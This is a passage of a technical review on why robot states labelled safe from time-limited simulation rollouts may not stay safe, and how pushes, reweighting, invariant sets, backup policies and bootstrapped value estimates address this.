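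### Dropping states with too short a future

Another remedy is to keep only states with at least H steps left before the time limit. The recording then includes any failure within H steps of a kept state, so a kept state can be falsely labeled safe only if its failure is more than H steps away. If every state that leads to failure does so within H steps, all the remaining labels are correct.

The count of remaining steps must run to the time limit, not to the last recorded step. If a robot falls at step 400, the recording ends there, so a program that required H more recorded steps would discard the steps just before the fall. Those steps are some of the most useful examples in the data, and their labels are certain.

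In the drift example, setting H = 400 removes every false label at x = 0.8, because all remaining visits have time to reach the edge. At x = 0.6, where the fall is 800 steps away, it only reduces the share of false labels from 80% to 67%. Across all recorded states, the share drops from 67% to 59%. Even with H = 1,000, which leaves only the starting states, half of the labels are still false, because discarding states cannot reveal a failure that takes longer than the whole episode.

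Discarding the end of each episode can also remove whole kinds of situations from the data. If robots on rough ground need at least 15 seconds to reach the stairs, discarding the last 10 seconds of a 20-second episode leaves no examples of a robot on stairs.

Choosing H requires knowing how long failures can take to appear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to a failure, and assumes that this failure always comes within some number of steps, H*. For motion policies that settle near a known, safe resting point, Vats and colleagues can calculate a time after which no new failure is possible, but there is no such calculation for a general walking policy.

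Knowing that the time to failure has a limit also doesn't tell us much about how many labels are wrong, which depends on how often the time to failure exceeds the time left in the recording. In the drift example, the limit is 2,000 steps, yet half of the 1,000-step episodes end with false labels. The fast instability has no limit, because a robot that starts close enough to 0 can take any number of steps to fall, but almost all of its labels are correct.

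Chen and colleagues' labelling rule keeps every state, including the last. When they train their own model, they limit the look-ahead to 200 steps, or to the end of the recorded trajectory if that comes sooner, so late states get a shorter look-ahead.

### Failures between time steps

Simulated rollouts also miss failures that begin and end between two time steps, because the simulator computes the safety signal only at those steps. Like truncation, this can only make the recorded worst value too low. But unlike truncation, it affects all parts of an episode equally, and shorter time steps reduce the error.

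How much this matters depends on whether the failure lasts. A robot that has fallen over is still on the floor at the next step, so the fall is recorded slightly late at worst. But a ball that brushes the robot's arm may touch it for only a few milliseconds. At 50 steps a second, a ball flying at 6 m/s moves 12 cm between steps, and a contact signal read only once per step could miss the touch.

For signals that change smoothly, the gap is usually small. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² and the signal is its position. If the simulator records it every 0.1 seconds, the highest recorded position can be at most 1.25 mm short of the true one. Knoedler and colleagues reduce such errors by fitting a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the recorded signals and taking the maximum of the curve. In the braking example the curve is exact. In general, the error of their method is at most

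(1/16) · Δt⁴ · max |d⁴h/dt⁴|

where Δt is the time between steps and h is the safety signal. Halving the time step therefore reduces this bound to a sixteenth. The bound requires a smooth signal, however, and Chen and colleagues' contact term jumps from −1 to 1 the moment a ball touches the robot. A curve through the values on either side of a missed touch would pass through −1 both times and show nothing in between.

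## How perturbed starting states expose unsafe regions

A longer episode reveals a failure only if the robot is in a state that leads to one, which is rare under a well-trained policy. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, simulated the Go2, a four-legged robot, on ground with random bumps and hollows. Its policy failed in about one rollout in 2,800, so collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 rollouts. At that rate, a batch of 2,048 rollouts, the number Chen and colleagues ran per task, would contain no failures about half the time. Further training makes failures even harder to find, because each improvement removes some of those that remain.

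Engineers therefore disturb the robot at the start of an episode. This can take the robot to states that the policy seldom visits, and it can make a failure happen during the episode that would otherwise happen after it ends.

### What a push changes

Suppose the drifting robot always starts at x = 0 in ordinary use. Every episode then ends at 0.5, halfway to the edge of the platform, and every label is false-safe, no matter how many episodes are run.

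If the simulator shoves the robot 0.6 m forward at step 0, the robot falls at step 800, and every state on the way gets a correct "unsafe" label. Any start above 0.5 m ends in a fall before the time limit. A shove of 0.4 m is too weak, since the robot is still at 0.9 m when time runs out.

In this example, the shove only saves simulation time, because the robot would have reached 0.6 on its own after 1,200 steps. The labels between 0 and 0.5 are still wrong, but the data are now enough to correct them, because the ordinary run ends at 0.5 and runs that start just beyond 0.5 fall.

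By contrast, the robot with the fast instability, whose lean grows by 2% a step, stays at a lean of exactly 0 forever if it starts there. The slightest nudge makes it fall. The label "unsafe" is correct for the nudged state, but the state at 0 remains persistently safe as long as nobody touches the robot.

A fall after a push can therefore mean either that ordinary operation eventually leads to failure, or that ordinary operation is safe and only the push is dangerous. Both cases produce the same label, so to tell them apart, an engineer has to run the policy without the push long enough to see whether it approaches the pushed state by itself.

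Starting states can also come from earlier rollouts instead of a push. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned model of the system to train a safety filter, which overrides actions that would lead to failure. They mixed ordinary starts with states from failed rollouts, where the filter needed more training, and states from high-reward rollouts, where too much caution would reduce performance most. When a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal, using only ordinary starts led to more failures and slightly worse performance, averaged over ten training runs.

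### Choosing starts near the predicted boundary

Each label takes a separate run of the fallback controller, so Sun and colleagues designed PRISM to choose the states whose labels would most improve the monitor. PRISM begins with three recordings of the robot doing its task, labels states at evenly spaced moments and trains a first monitor. It then repeatedly makes three more recordings, labels states densely where the monitor tends to be wrong and sparsely elsewhere, and retrains the monitor. All the starting states are ones the robot passes through during the task without being pushed.

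Sun and colleagues compared PRISM with uniform sampling in simulation:

| Choice of starts | Task recordings | Labels | Accuracy on unsafe states | Accuracy on safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

PRISM missed 12.1% of unsafe states, compared with 21.7% for uniform sampling with nearly the same number of labels. Its miss rate was within 1.3 percentage points of the rate for a uniform sample 71% larger.

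PRISM's labels and the smaller uniform sample each contained about 2,000 unsafe states, so the improvement did not come from finding more of them. PRISM's labels may have been more informative because they lay closer to the boundary, or because they came from 54 recordings instead of 30. The number of recordings seems to matter a great deal, since accuracy on unsafe states rose by 10.9 points between the two uniform samples, which have about the same number of labels per recording. Sun and colleagues do not report results for a uniform sample of about 7,300 labels from 54 recordings, which would separate the two explanations.

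Each row also describes a single training run, with no error bars. PRISM's accuracy on unsafe states was 74.2% after five cycles, 73.5% after nine and 77.2% after thirteen. If Sun and colleagues had stopped after thirteen cycles, with 5,801 labels, PRISM would have looked no better than the smaller uniform sample. The last four cycles added 10.7 points, and we can't tell from one run how much of that gain would happen again. Each label also comes from a single run of the fallback controller, but this matters less because Sun and colleagues report that the typical unsafe outcome in their task, an arm collision, hardly varies between runs.

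A monitor can also become more accurate on unsafe states simply by classifying more states as unsafe. When Sun and colleagues changed only the decision threshold of another monitor, its accuracy on unsafe states rose from 81.5% to 99.4%, while its accuracy on safe states fell from 98.9% to 62.1%. In the middle of that range, accuracy on unsafe states rose about one and a half points for each point lost on safe states. At that rate, PRISM's 2.1-point loss on safe states would explain about a third of its 9.6-point advantage on unsafe ones.

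The trade-off was worse on data from the physical robot. PRISM reached 94.1% on unsafe states, compared with 88.7% for a uniform sample of similar size, but only 70.0% on safe states, compared with 82.2% for the uniform sample. The experiments make it plausible that well-chosen starting states reduce the number of labels needed, but they do not establish by how much.

Well-chosen starting states do not expose failures that appear only when the physics changes. Sun and colleagues tested a trained monitor while varying the simulator's physics. Its accuracy on unsafe states stayed at about 88% when they changed joint damping or motor gains, but fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when they increased friction. With more grip, the robot's feet cannot slip slightly as it brakes, so the fallback controller's hard stop tips the robot over the edge of its feet.

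The number of unsafe test states rose by about 510 with the higher friction, and the number the monitor missed rose by about 490. This is consistent with the monitor still recognising the old failures but missing nearly all the new ones.

### The share of unsafe labels depends on the test

The choice of perturbations also affects how many labels come out unsafe. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal past hazards, with 10,000 episodes for each condition. A run counted as failed if the robot missed its goal or exceeded its safety limit. The policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 3.0% with noise in its actions. With noise in both its actions and its sensor readings, it failed in 68% when the noise followed a bell curve and in 48% when the noise was uniform, at the same noise setting. This noise lasted for the whole episode,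 but the choice of perturbations to the starting state can shift the failure rate in the same way.

*Importance weighting* can correct the rate if the engineer knows how often each start occurs in the test and in use. Each failure from a start s gets the weight

w(s) = P(s) / q(s)

where P(s) is the probability of that start in use and q(s) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

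Suppose that half of 2,000 test starts come from a hard region that makes up only 2% of deployment. From there 40% of runs fail, against 1% from everywhere else. The test then produces 400 failures inside the region and 10 outside it, a raw failure rate of 20.5%. The weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 inside the region and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 outside it, so the corrected rate is

(400 × 0.04 + 10 × 1.96) / 2,000 = 1.8%

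The 10 failures outside the hard region contribute more to this estimate than the 400 inside it. There could easily have been 7 or 13 outside failures by chance, which would have moved the estimate to 1.5% or 2.1%. A test with 2,000 ordinary starts would have been about as precise, but it would have produced only about 36 failed runs for training a monitor. The most precise test would draw about 9% of its starts from the hard region, but it would also produce fewer failed runs for training than this one did.

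He and colleagues tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They favoured risky scenes in their 50 trials and reweighted the results. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. Because the weights were uneven, the 50 trials were equivalent to only 12.4 equally weighted ones by a standard formula, (ΣW)²/ΣW², where W is the weight of each trial.

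A cap on the weights makes it possible to guarantee an upper bound on the failure rate. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of starts from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

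Z + √(2v ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where Z is the reweighted failure rate in the test, v is the variance of the weighted outcomes and N is the number of runs.

Dietrich and colleagues first tried this on a car braking behind another car, where 0.845% of starts led to a collision. These starts lay in a small region that their model had learned well, and the bound approached the true rate much faster than one from ordinary sampling. They then tried a quadrotor with twelve state variables, where the learned region missed some failures. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. The missed failures did not invalidate the guarantee, because most starts still came from the ordinary distribution.

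Reweighting corrects how much each start counts, but not the labels. In the drift example, it also removes the evidence that the shove provided. If half of the test runs start at 0 and half at 0.6, half of them fail. But the robot never starts at 0.6 in ordinary use, so those runs get a weight of zero and the corrected failure rate is 0%. That rate is correct for the first 1,000 steps, but every ordinary run ends in a fall at step 2,000, so the failure rate with no time limit is 100%.

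### Failures that need repeated pushes

Tests of walking robots often include only one push. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot walks for five seconds and receives a 0.1-second push at some point between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. It passes if it is still walking at the end. *Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies a random force to a humanoid and checks whether it remains standing for four seconds. Chen and colleagues' episodes on flat and rough ground also start with one disturbance and have none afterward.

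A test that pushes a robot only once can miss failures that build up over several pushes, however long the test continues afterwards. For example, a robot might fall when its lean reaches 1. Each push adds 0.6, and the lean halves every second as the robot recovers. The robot survives any single push, and if pushes come every two seconds, the lean never exceeds 0.8. If they come every second, the lean reaches 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, and the robot falls on the third push. A "safe" label from the single-push test is correct as long as no second push comes, but it would mislead someone who planned to use the robot in a crowd.

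Shi and colleagues showed in 2024 that sequences of small disturbances could make state-of-the-art controllers for four-legged robots fail, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). Their attacks combined misleading commands, altered sensor readings and physical pushes, and worked in cases where a single kind of disturbance did not.

*Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion* spreads its pushes across the walking cycle and notes that the same push can be easier or harder to survive depending on when it comes. If every episode begins in the same stance, a push at step 0 always hits the robot at the same point in its stride, so the data provide little information about pushes that come while one foot is in the air.

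### States that never arise in use

Perturbations can also produce states that the robot would never reach in practice. A simulator that sets joint positions at random may start the robot with a foot below the floor, or moving in a way that no push could cause. If the robot then falls, the label "unsafe" is correct for the simulated state but irrelevant to deployment.

Such examples can do harm if they displace useful ones. He and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a small classification task that had one general rule and ten regions of exceptions. They trained the same network on two sets with equal numbers of ordinary and exceptional examples. One set covered ten ordinary regions but only one exception, and the other covered all ten exceptions but only one ordinary region. Covering all the exceptions raised accuracy on the nine that the first set lacked from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered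 accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%. If the exceptions never occur in use, this change in coverage only lowers accuracy.

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes two checks that help weed out meaningless tests. For one group of invented tasks, at least 10 of 12 proposed starting states must produce a valid scene. For tests that change something during a run, the policy must succeed every time without the change, so that any failure comes from the change. Engineers could apply a similar check to pushes by repeating each failed run without the push. If the robot still falls, the push was not needed to cause the fall.

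### Random, guided and adversarial search

Random perturbation is slow at finding rare failures, but the probabilities of the perturbations are known, so the results are easy to convert into a failure rate. Random perturbation also does not require guessing where the failures are.

Guided search learns from earlier failures. He and colleagues trained a model to score how risky each of 10,000 possible bumps or hollows would be for the Go2 in its current state. They then chose risky terrain more often, but kept a small chance of choosing any other. In about 120,000 guided rollouts, the original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 times expected on random terrain.

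Guided data can also help train a better policy. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, He and colleagues retrained one policy on guided data and another on random data, with the same training settings in each round. After twelve rounds, the average failure rate was 2.34% with guided data and 3.36% with random data.

Guided search may miss failures unlike those it has already found, as happened with Dietrich and colleagues' quadrotor. Reweighting cannot correct for starting states that the search never tried.

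Adversarial search looks for the disturbances that do the most damage. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a second policy to disturb a humanoid robot and limits the number of steps at which it can attack. Without this limit, the attacker spreads its attacks over moments when the robot is stable and misses the few when it is vulnerable. The robot's policy may then just learn to move more cautiously, which leaves the weakness in place.

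An attacker may also keep finding the same weakness, so *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) searches for many kinds of difficult terrain. It notes that few studies had focused on generating failures for legged robots.

Every fall that an adversary causes shows that a particular state or sequence of disturbances is dangerous. But the number of falls is a poor guide to how often the robot will fail in use, because the adversary picks cases for their difficulty. Reweighting the cases to correct for this would require the adversary's probability of picking each one, and an optimiser that returns the worst case it can find does not provide those probabilities.

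A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. *SafeMind* (2026) tested its controller for four-legged robots with a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of friction, 0.3 seconds without perception and an abrupt 10 cm change in ground height. The robot did not fail in any of the 200 episodes for each test, while competing controllers failed in 3% to 8%, so the tests were hard enough to separate the controllers. But with 95% confidence, zero failures in 200 independent episodes only rules out failure rates above about 1.5% for that disturbance. The result also doesn't cover a push while perception is out, the kind of combination Shi and colleagues exploited.

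All three kinds of search also miss failures that come after the time limit. An adversary that can shift the drifting robot's start by up to 0.4 m finds no falls within 1,000 steps. The safety margin can still provide a warning. Without a shift, the robot ends the episode 0.5 m from the edge, and with the largest permitted shift it ends 0.1 m away, still moving forward.

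## When a safe final state does imply lasting safety

A robot that ends its episode 0.1 m from the edge and still moving forward will clearly not stay safe. A robot that has recovered from a push and ends its episode walking steadily looks much safer, but its recording also stops at step T. Inferring that a state is persistently safe because the episode ended safely requires premises about what happens after that step.

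### The premises

Three premises ensure that the system keeps following the same rule after step T:

- The recorded state is complete, so nothing outside it affects what happens next.
- The policy and its surroundings stay as they are.
- No further disturbance comes, or at least none larger than the policy can absorb.

They do not rule out a fall. The drifting robot satisfies all three and still walks off its platform. Once they hold, though, any one of the following completes the inference:

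- The final state lies in an invariant set that contains no failures.
- Every *doomed* state, meaning one that is safe now but from which the policy later fails, fails within a known number of steps H, and the last H steps of the recording contain no failure.
- The robot has returned to ordinary running, and the policy never fails in ordinary running.

The premise about the invariant set is as strong as the conclusion, because the states that a persistently safe state later passes through already form a failure-free invariant set. The premise therefore helps only if someone can establish the invariance without observing the future. The premise about ordinary running is the same kind of claim, except that nobody has specified which states belong to the set.

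### Hidden parts of the state

Suppose a humanoid stands still, and all 123 numbers that its policy receives stay the same from one step to the next. Based on those numbers alone, the robot has reached an invariant set with one member. But if its battery has an hour of charge left, the robot will fall when the motors lose power. If the state includes the charge, it changes at every step, so the set is no longer invariant. Motor heat and worn gears can cause the same problem. A simulator that does not model the battery will never produce this fall, however long the episode.

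Sometimes the hidden part comes from the definition of failure. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trained a system to play Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One of its safety rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. If one submarine picked up its diver five steps ago and another at the same depth did so 29 steps ago, the first can have enough time to surface when the second does not. A label that depends only on the current picture would then be wrong for one of them.

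In their theory, Goodall and Belardinelli make the state complete by adding a small automaton that keeps count and has 31 positions for this rule. For the game, where the input is images, they rely on a learned model with memory.

### Changes and disturbances after the recording

A safe label applies only to the version of the policy it was computed for. Chen and colleagues trained the physical robot's flat-ground policy for 30,000 iterations but deployed the version from iteration 6,000, so a label for one version does not apply to the other.

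A later change in commands or conditions can also make the robot fall. The requested walking speed is one of the policy's inputs, so a robot that would walk forever at half a metre a second may fall when the operator asks for a fast turn. A floor that was dry during the recording may also be wet afterwards.

As for disturbances, their size can matter as much as their presence. Suppose a robot's lean shrinks by 10% at every step while a steady wind adds an amount d, and the robot falls if the lean exceeds 1:

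x_{t+1} = 0.9 x_t + d

With a wind of d = 0.1, the lean of a robot that starts upright keeps growing but never exceeds 1. With d = 0.11, the robot falls at step 23, in under half a second at 50 steps a second. The set of leans up to 1 is therefore invariant only for the weaker wind. If the disturbances are random and have no upper limit, there may be no invariant set, which is why Eisele and colleagues define safety only over a finite horizon.

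In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler and colleagues tested this on a small quadcopter whose intended flight paths led through an obstacle. They compared two safety filters, both of which predicted five seconds ahead. The ordinary filter, which predicted the quadcopter's motion without disturbances, let it collide on all six paths. The other filter, which used the worst of 64 sampled disturbances, avoided the obstacle every time. The ordinary filter also avoided the obstacle with a more cautious setting, but finding that setting took tuning. Since both filters had the same horizon, the difference came from the unmodelled disturbances.

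### Endings that come just before a failure

Some recordings end safely because a person stepped in. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot data collected under supervision, where a person stops the robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The final state is safe at that moment, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

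For example, a cart moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop. If someone catches it 10 cm from a wall, the recording contains no failure, even though braking alone could not have prevented a collision. Chen and colleagues' rule would label every state on this run "safe". Better supervision makes the problem worse, because a very attentive supervisor's dataset may contain no failures at all.

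Unlike a time limit, which ends episodes regardless of what the robot is doing, a supervisor may end an episode because the robot's behavior is worrying. A safe final state is then evidence of danger. Feldman and colleagues' rule labels such a state unsafe, which makes better use of that evidence than labeling it safe.

### What "sufficiently trained" covers

Chen and colleagues' safe labels depend on the policy being sufficiently trained. This condition mainly supports the premise that the policy never fails in ordinary running. It also gives some support to the premise about disturbances, if training included similar ones. For instance, the physical robot's policy trained on floors with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.0, but not on more slippery ones.

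Training does little to prevent slow failures. Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards, giving them less weight. Chen and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 per step, so a penalty for falling keeps 61% of its weight one second ahead, 8% at five seconds and 0.004% at 20 seconds. Training therefore gives a policy almost no reason to correct a slow drift toward a fall until the fall is a few seconds away, which may be too late.

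More training can even make safe endings less trustworthy. Pardo and colleagues' hopper was very well trained by the standard of its 300-step task, and it dived just before the time limit.

A policy also cannot learn to conserve battery power if the simulator leaves out the battery, and training doesn't establish how long a doomed state takes to fail. Most of Chen and colleagues' safe labels on flat ground are probably correct, but how quickly robots fall is better evidence of this than the amount of training. A robot that has lost its balance usually falls within a second or two, and the episodes continue much longer than that after the opening push.

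### When the worst moment falls inside the rollout

Since V(x₀) = max { V̄(x₀), V(x_T) }, the recorded worst value V̄ can be too low. Knoedler and colleagues ask when it can still replace V in a safety filter. Their theorem requires that for every start with V̄(x₀) ≤ 0,

V̄(x₀) > V(x_T)

The maximum is then V̄(x₀), so V̄ and V agree on every state that V̄ classifies as safe. V̄ is therefore a valid control barrier function. The strict inequality excludes a robot at rest, because its signal never changes, and a robot in a perfectly regular walk, because its worst moment recurs with every stride. But V̄ and V also agree if V̄(x₀) = V(x_T), so the argument extends to these cases.

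A corollary replaces the condition on values with a condition on time. Suppose there is a time T̃ such that, from every start classified as safe, the worst moment of the infinite run comes before T̃. Then any rollout longer than T̃ is long enough. Knoedler and colleagues point out that a policy meets this condition if it steers the system to a safe resting state, or into an invariant set, within a known time.

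A recording cannot confirm the theorem's condition, because it does not include V(x_T), but it can sometimes show that the condition fails. If the worst signal comes at the last step, V(x_T) is at least that high and the strict inequality cannot hold. The drifting robot is closest to the edge at the end of every episode it survives, so all its safe endings fail this test. A robot that stumbles early and then walks steadily passes, but it could still be walking towards a staircase, so passing does not prove safety.

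### When the system settles at a known rate

For some systems, one can calculate how long the rollout has to be. Vats and colleagues study motion policies that assign a velocity to every position of a robot arm and draw the arm towards a single resting point. They assume that the arm gets within a distance η of this point after a time they can compute, stays that close, and cannot fail there.

The time comes from a *Lyapunov function* L, which behaves like a store of energy that the system keeps losing. Let d be the distance to the resting point. Vats and colleagues require L to lie between c₁d² and c₂d² and to shrink at a rate of at least α. It follows that

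d(t) ≤ √(c₂/c₁) · d₀ · e^(−αt/2)

where d₀ is the starting distance. Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for t gives the rollout length:

T = (2/α) · ln( √(c₂/c₁) · d₀ / η )

With α = 1, c₂/c₁ = 4, d₀ = 1 and η = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2 × 1 / 0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69, and T is about 7.4 time units. Starting ten times further away adds only 4.6 units, and halving the tolerance adds 1.4.

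The proof treats the times before and after T separately. Any failure before T appears in the rollout. After T, the arm is within η of the resting point, where failure is impossible. A rollout of length T without a failure therefore proves that the starting state is persistently safe.

Stopping the rollout as soon as the arm comes within η is not enough, because the inequality allows an arm at that distance to swing out to √(c₂/c₁) · η (0.1 in the example) before it settles. An engineer who wants to stop this early has to check that the larger region is also free of failures.

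The result also depends on the rate α being correct. If α is really 0.5, the required time doubles to 14.8. After 7.4 units the arm could still be 0.32 from the resting point, more than six times the tolerance, and an obstacle could lie in between.

A walking robot at best settles into a repeating gait rather than at a resting point. A similar proof would need a guaranteed rate at which the robot's full state returns to that gait. The gait itself may not stay safe on stairs or among flying balls.

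### Backup policies and fallback policies

It is often easier to know a small region where a system can remain safe than to prove that the system always converges. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to distinguish two kinds of emergency manoeuvre. A *backup policy* has a known invariant set free of failures, called its *terminal set*. Once the system enters this set, the policy keeps it there, and the policy can also bring the system in safely from some neighbouring states within a time T. A *fallback policy* can be any manoeuvre that seems worth trying, such as braking or swerving, and need not lead to such a set.

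Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, show how a terminal set completes the inference. Let b(x) be zero or less when x is in the terminal set and positive otherwise. A starting state passes their test if

max { V̄(x₀) , b(x_T) } ≤ 0

The run then has no failure up to T, ends in the terminal set, and never leaves it under the backup policy. b(x_T) replaces the unknown V(x_T). If T is too short, some runs won't reach the set in time, and the test will reject safe states. This is the opposite of the error in Chen and colleagues' labels.

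Rabiee and Safari note that engineers can usually use Lyapunov functions to construct terminal sets around resting points. These sets are often small, but the states that can safely reach them form a much larger invariant set. To enlarge it further, Rabiee and Safari train a neural network as an additional backup policy. They demonstrate this approach on a pendulum that must balance upright.

The network may be useless at the start of training without endangering the pendulum. A bad policy rarely reaches the terminal set, so few states pass the test, but each state that passes is still safe. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poorly trained policy, though it requires an accurate model of the pendulum because the test relies on predicted runs.

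Sun and colleagues' fallback controller, which brings a humanoid to a stable stance, resembles a backup policy in this sense. To qualify as one, it would need a proof that the robot stays up once it reaches the stance.

According to Kim and colleagues, a successful rollout of a fallback policy shows only that the manoeuvre is safe up to T. The filter also loses *recursive feasibility*, the guarantee that if it has a permitted action now, it will have one at every later step. Without this guarantee, a filter can follow its rules and still reach a state where no action satisfies them. In that case, Kim and colleagues' filter follows the manoeuvre with the largest predicted safety margin, which is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

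The test used a simulated hospital, where stretchers as wide as the corridor come towards a robot at 3 m/s. The robot's top speed is 2.85 m/s, and the filter predicts 7.2 seconds ahead. Suppose the robot is already retreating at full speed with a stretcher 3 m behind it. The gap shrinks by 0.15 m every second, so it is still 1.9 m at the end of the prediction, and the retreat counts as safe. If the corridor has no exit, the stretcher hits the robot after 20 seconds.

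The robot could escape by entering a room and waiting there. Kim and colleagues' filter, which chose among many manoeuvres including this one, succeeded in 86 of 100 test cases, compared with 14 for the best filter with a single fixed retreat. A version that had the same manoeuvres but always chose the smallest change to the robot's command succeeded only once, so having a room to enter was not enough.

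Filters that relied on backup policies also did badly, and one common type failed in every case. Kim and colleagues had verified the backup policies in advance, but only for the initial conditions, and the new obstacles made them invalid. The theory assumes that the surroundings stay the same, so these failures don't contradict it, but they do show how much depends on that assumption in a busy corridor.

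### A limit on the time to failure

If every doomed state fails within H steps, a rollout can establish lasting safety without a terminal set. A state followed by H safe steps cannot be doomed, so it and every later state on the run, including the last, are persistently safe. If H is at most 1,000, a 1,000-step episode without a failure would therefore have no false-safe labels, and the engineer would not need to discard its final states.

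*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* illustrates such a limit with a car approaching a pedestrian. The driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop, which is five seconds at 30 m/s with braking at 6 m/s². If the braking car has not hit anything by then, it has stopped and won't hit anything later. The limit exists because the car comes to rest in a safe state, so this case also has an invariant set.

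But the paper's assumption covers only states from which *every* sequence of actions leads to a failure. Labels for a fixed policy need a limit on the number of steps before failure from any state where that policy fails, including states from which a better policy could recover. The drifting robot could step back from the edge at almost any time, so it can recover from nearly all of its states and the paper's limit could be very short. Under its actual policy, though, it can take 2,000 steps to fall. An engineer who applied the paper's limit to that policy would wrongly conclude that the robot was safe.

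Even for states beyond rescue, a limit may not exist. Suppose that a robot's lean grows by 2% per step and its motors can reduce it by at most 0.02 per step:

x_{t+1} = 1.02 x_t − 0.02

The motors exactly cancel the growth at x = 1, but above that, the excess over 1 grows by 2% at every step. If the robot falls when x exceeds 2, it takes 349 steps to fall from 1.001 and 698 steps from 1.000001. The fall can take arbitrarily long if the robot starts close enough to 1, so no finite H covers every doomed state. States this close to the boundary may be rare enough not to matter in practice, but the assumption is then an approximation. By contrast, a limit always exists in a deterministic system with finitely many states, because a run that returns to an earlier state repeats forever.

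The limit also affects how strongly training must punish failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* proves that safe actions are always preferable if the penalty C, which the system receives at every step after a failure, satisfies

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if failures come within 10 steps. If they can take 1,000 steps, it has to be about 23,000.

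In practice, H is usually a guess. The same paper tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated walking and running robots and chose 10 because it worked slightly better. A larger H would be more likely to include every failure, but errors in the learned model add up over longer predictions.

Goodall and Belardinelli similarly assume that if the chance of eventual failure under their backup policy reaches a chosen threshold, the chance of failure within H steps does too. They suggest increasing H until the system is as safe as required. This is a sensible way to tune H, but it cannot confirm the assumption if the test episodes are too short to include slow failures.

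Another option is to define failure more broadly. Xue and colleagues count states close to a violation as unsafe, so that a doomed state reaches failure in fewer predicted steps. They ask a language model to write the broader definition from a description of the task, then check that the definition includes every known unsafe example without including too much of the safe data.

If the drifting robot's failure line moved from 1 m to 0.5 m, every robot that started above 0 would cross it within 1,000 steps, so none of those episodes would be falsely labeled safe. But a robot marching safely in place at 0.6 m would also be labeled unsafe.

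### Long horizons without a terminal condition

Many engineers leave out terminal sets and simply look further ahead. They do this in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans a short stretch of the future, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. Knoedler and colleagues say that practitioners often use such controllers without a terminal constraint "to wide success", and Kim and colleagues make the same point. Knoedler and colleagues also cite a proof that a sufficiently long horizon can guarantee recursive feasibility, though the length required depends on the system.

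This is evidence that many failures appear within a practical horizon. It applies less well to labels, because a controller replaces its plan many times before reaching its end. If the last part of a plan leads towards a wall, the controller can still turn away in a later plan, but a false-safe label stays in the data unless someone checks it.

When Knoedler and colleagues disturbed the simulated Segway, a predictive controller without a terminal constraint violated the safety limits from every starting state they tested. The controller had planned for a Segway without disturbances, so the missing terminal constraint may not have caused the violations.

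In simulated races with a one-fifth-scale car, the rollout-based filter reduced the crash rate to 9%, from 80% without a filter. A simpler filter without rollouts reduced it to 15%, so most of the benefit came from having a filter at all. With the rollout-based filter, the car still hit the edge of the track about once a lap.

Their comparison of horizons on the undisturbed Segway, where 10 seconds worked about as well as 30, is the most relevant to the question about labels. It would justify labelling the states in the safe region "safe for 30 seconds". Calling them persistently safe would still require a reason why a Segway that has stayed up for 30 seconds cannot fall later, such as proof that it has settled into an invariant set.

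## Filling in the missing future with a learned estimate

Without a terminal set or a known settling rate, an engineer can still estimate what follows a truncated episode, because other episodes may have passed through its final state and continued. The method of So and colleagues applies this idea by using the model's current estimate for the final state in place of the rest of the run. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, since the model's own output becomes part of its training target.

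### How one equation joins episodes

Bootstrapping relies on the recursion that V obeys under a fixed policy:

V(x) = max { ℓ(x) , V(x′) }

This is the *safety Bellman equation*, where x′ is the state that follows x. To learn V from it, a program takes a recorded step from x to x′, computes the right-hand side using its current estimate of V(x′), and moves its estimate of V(x) towards the result.

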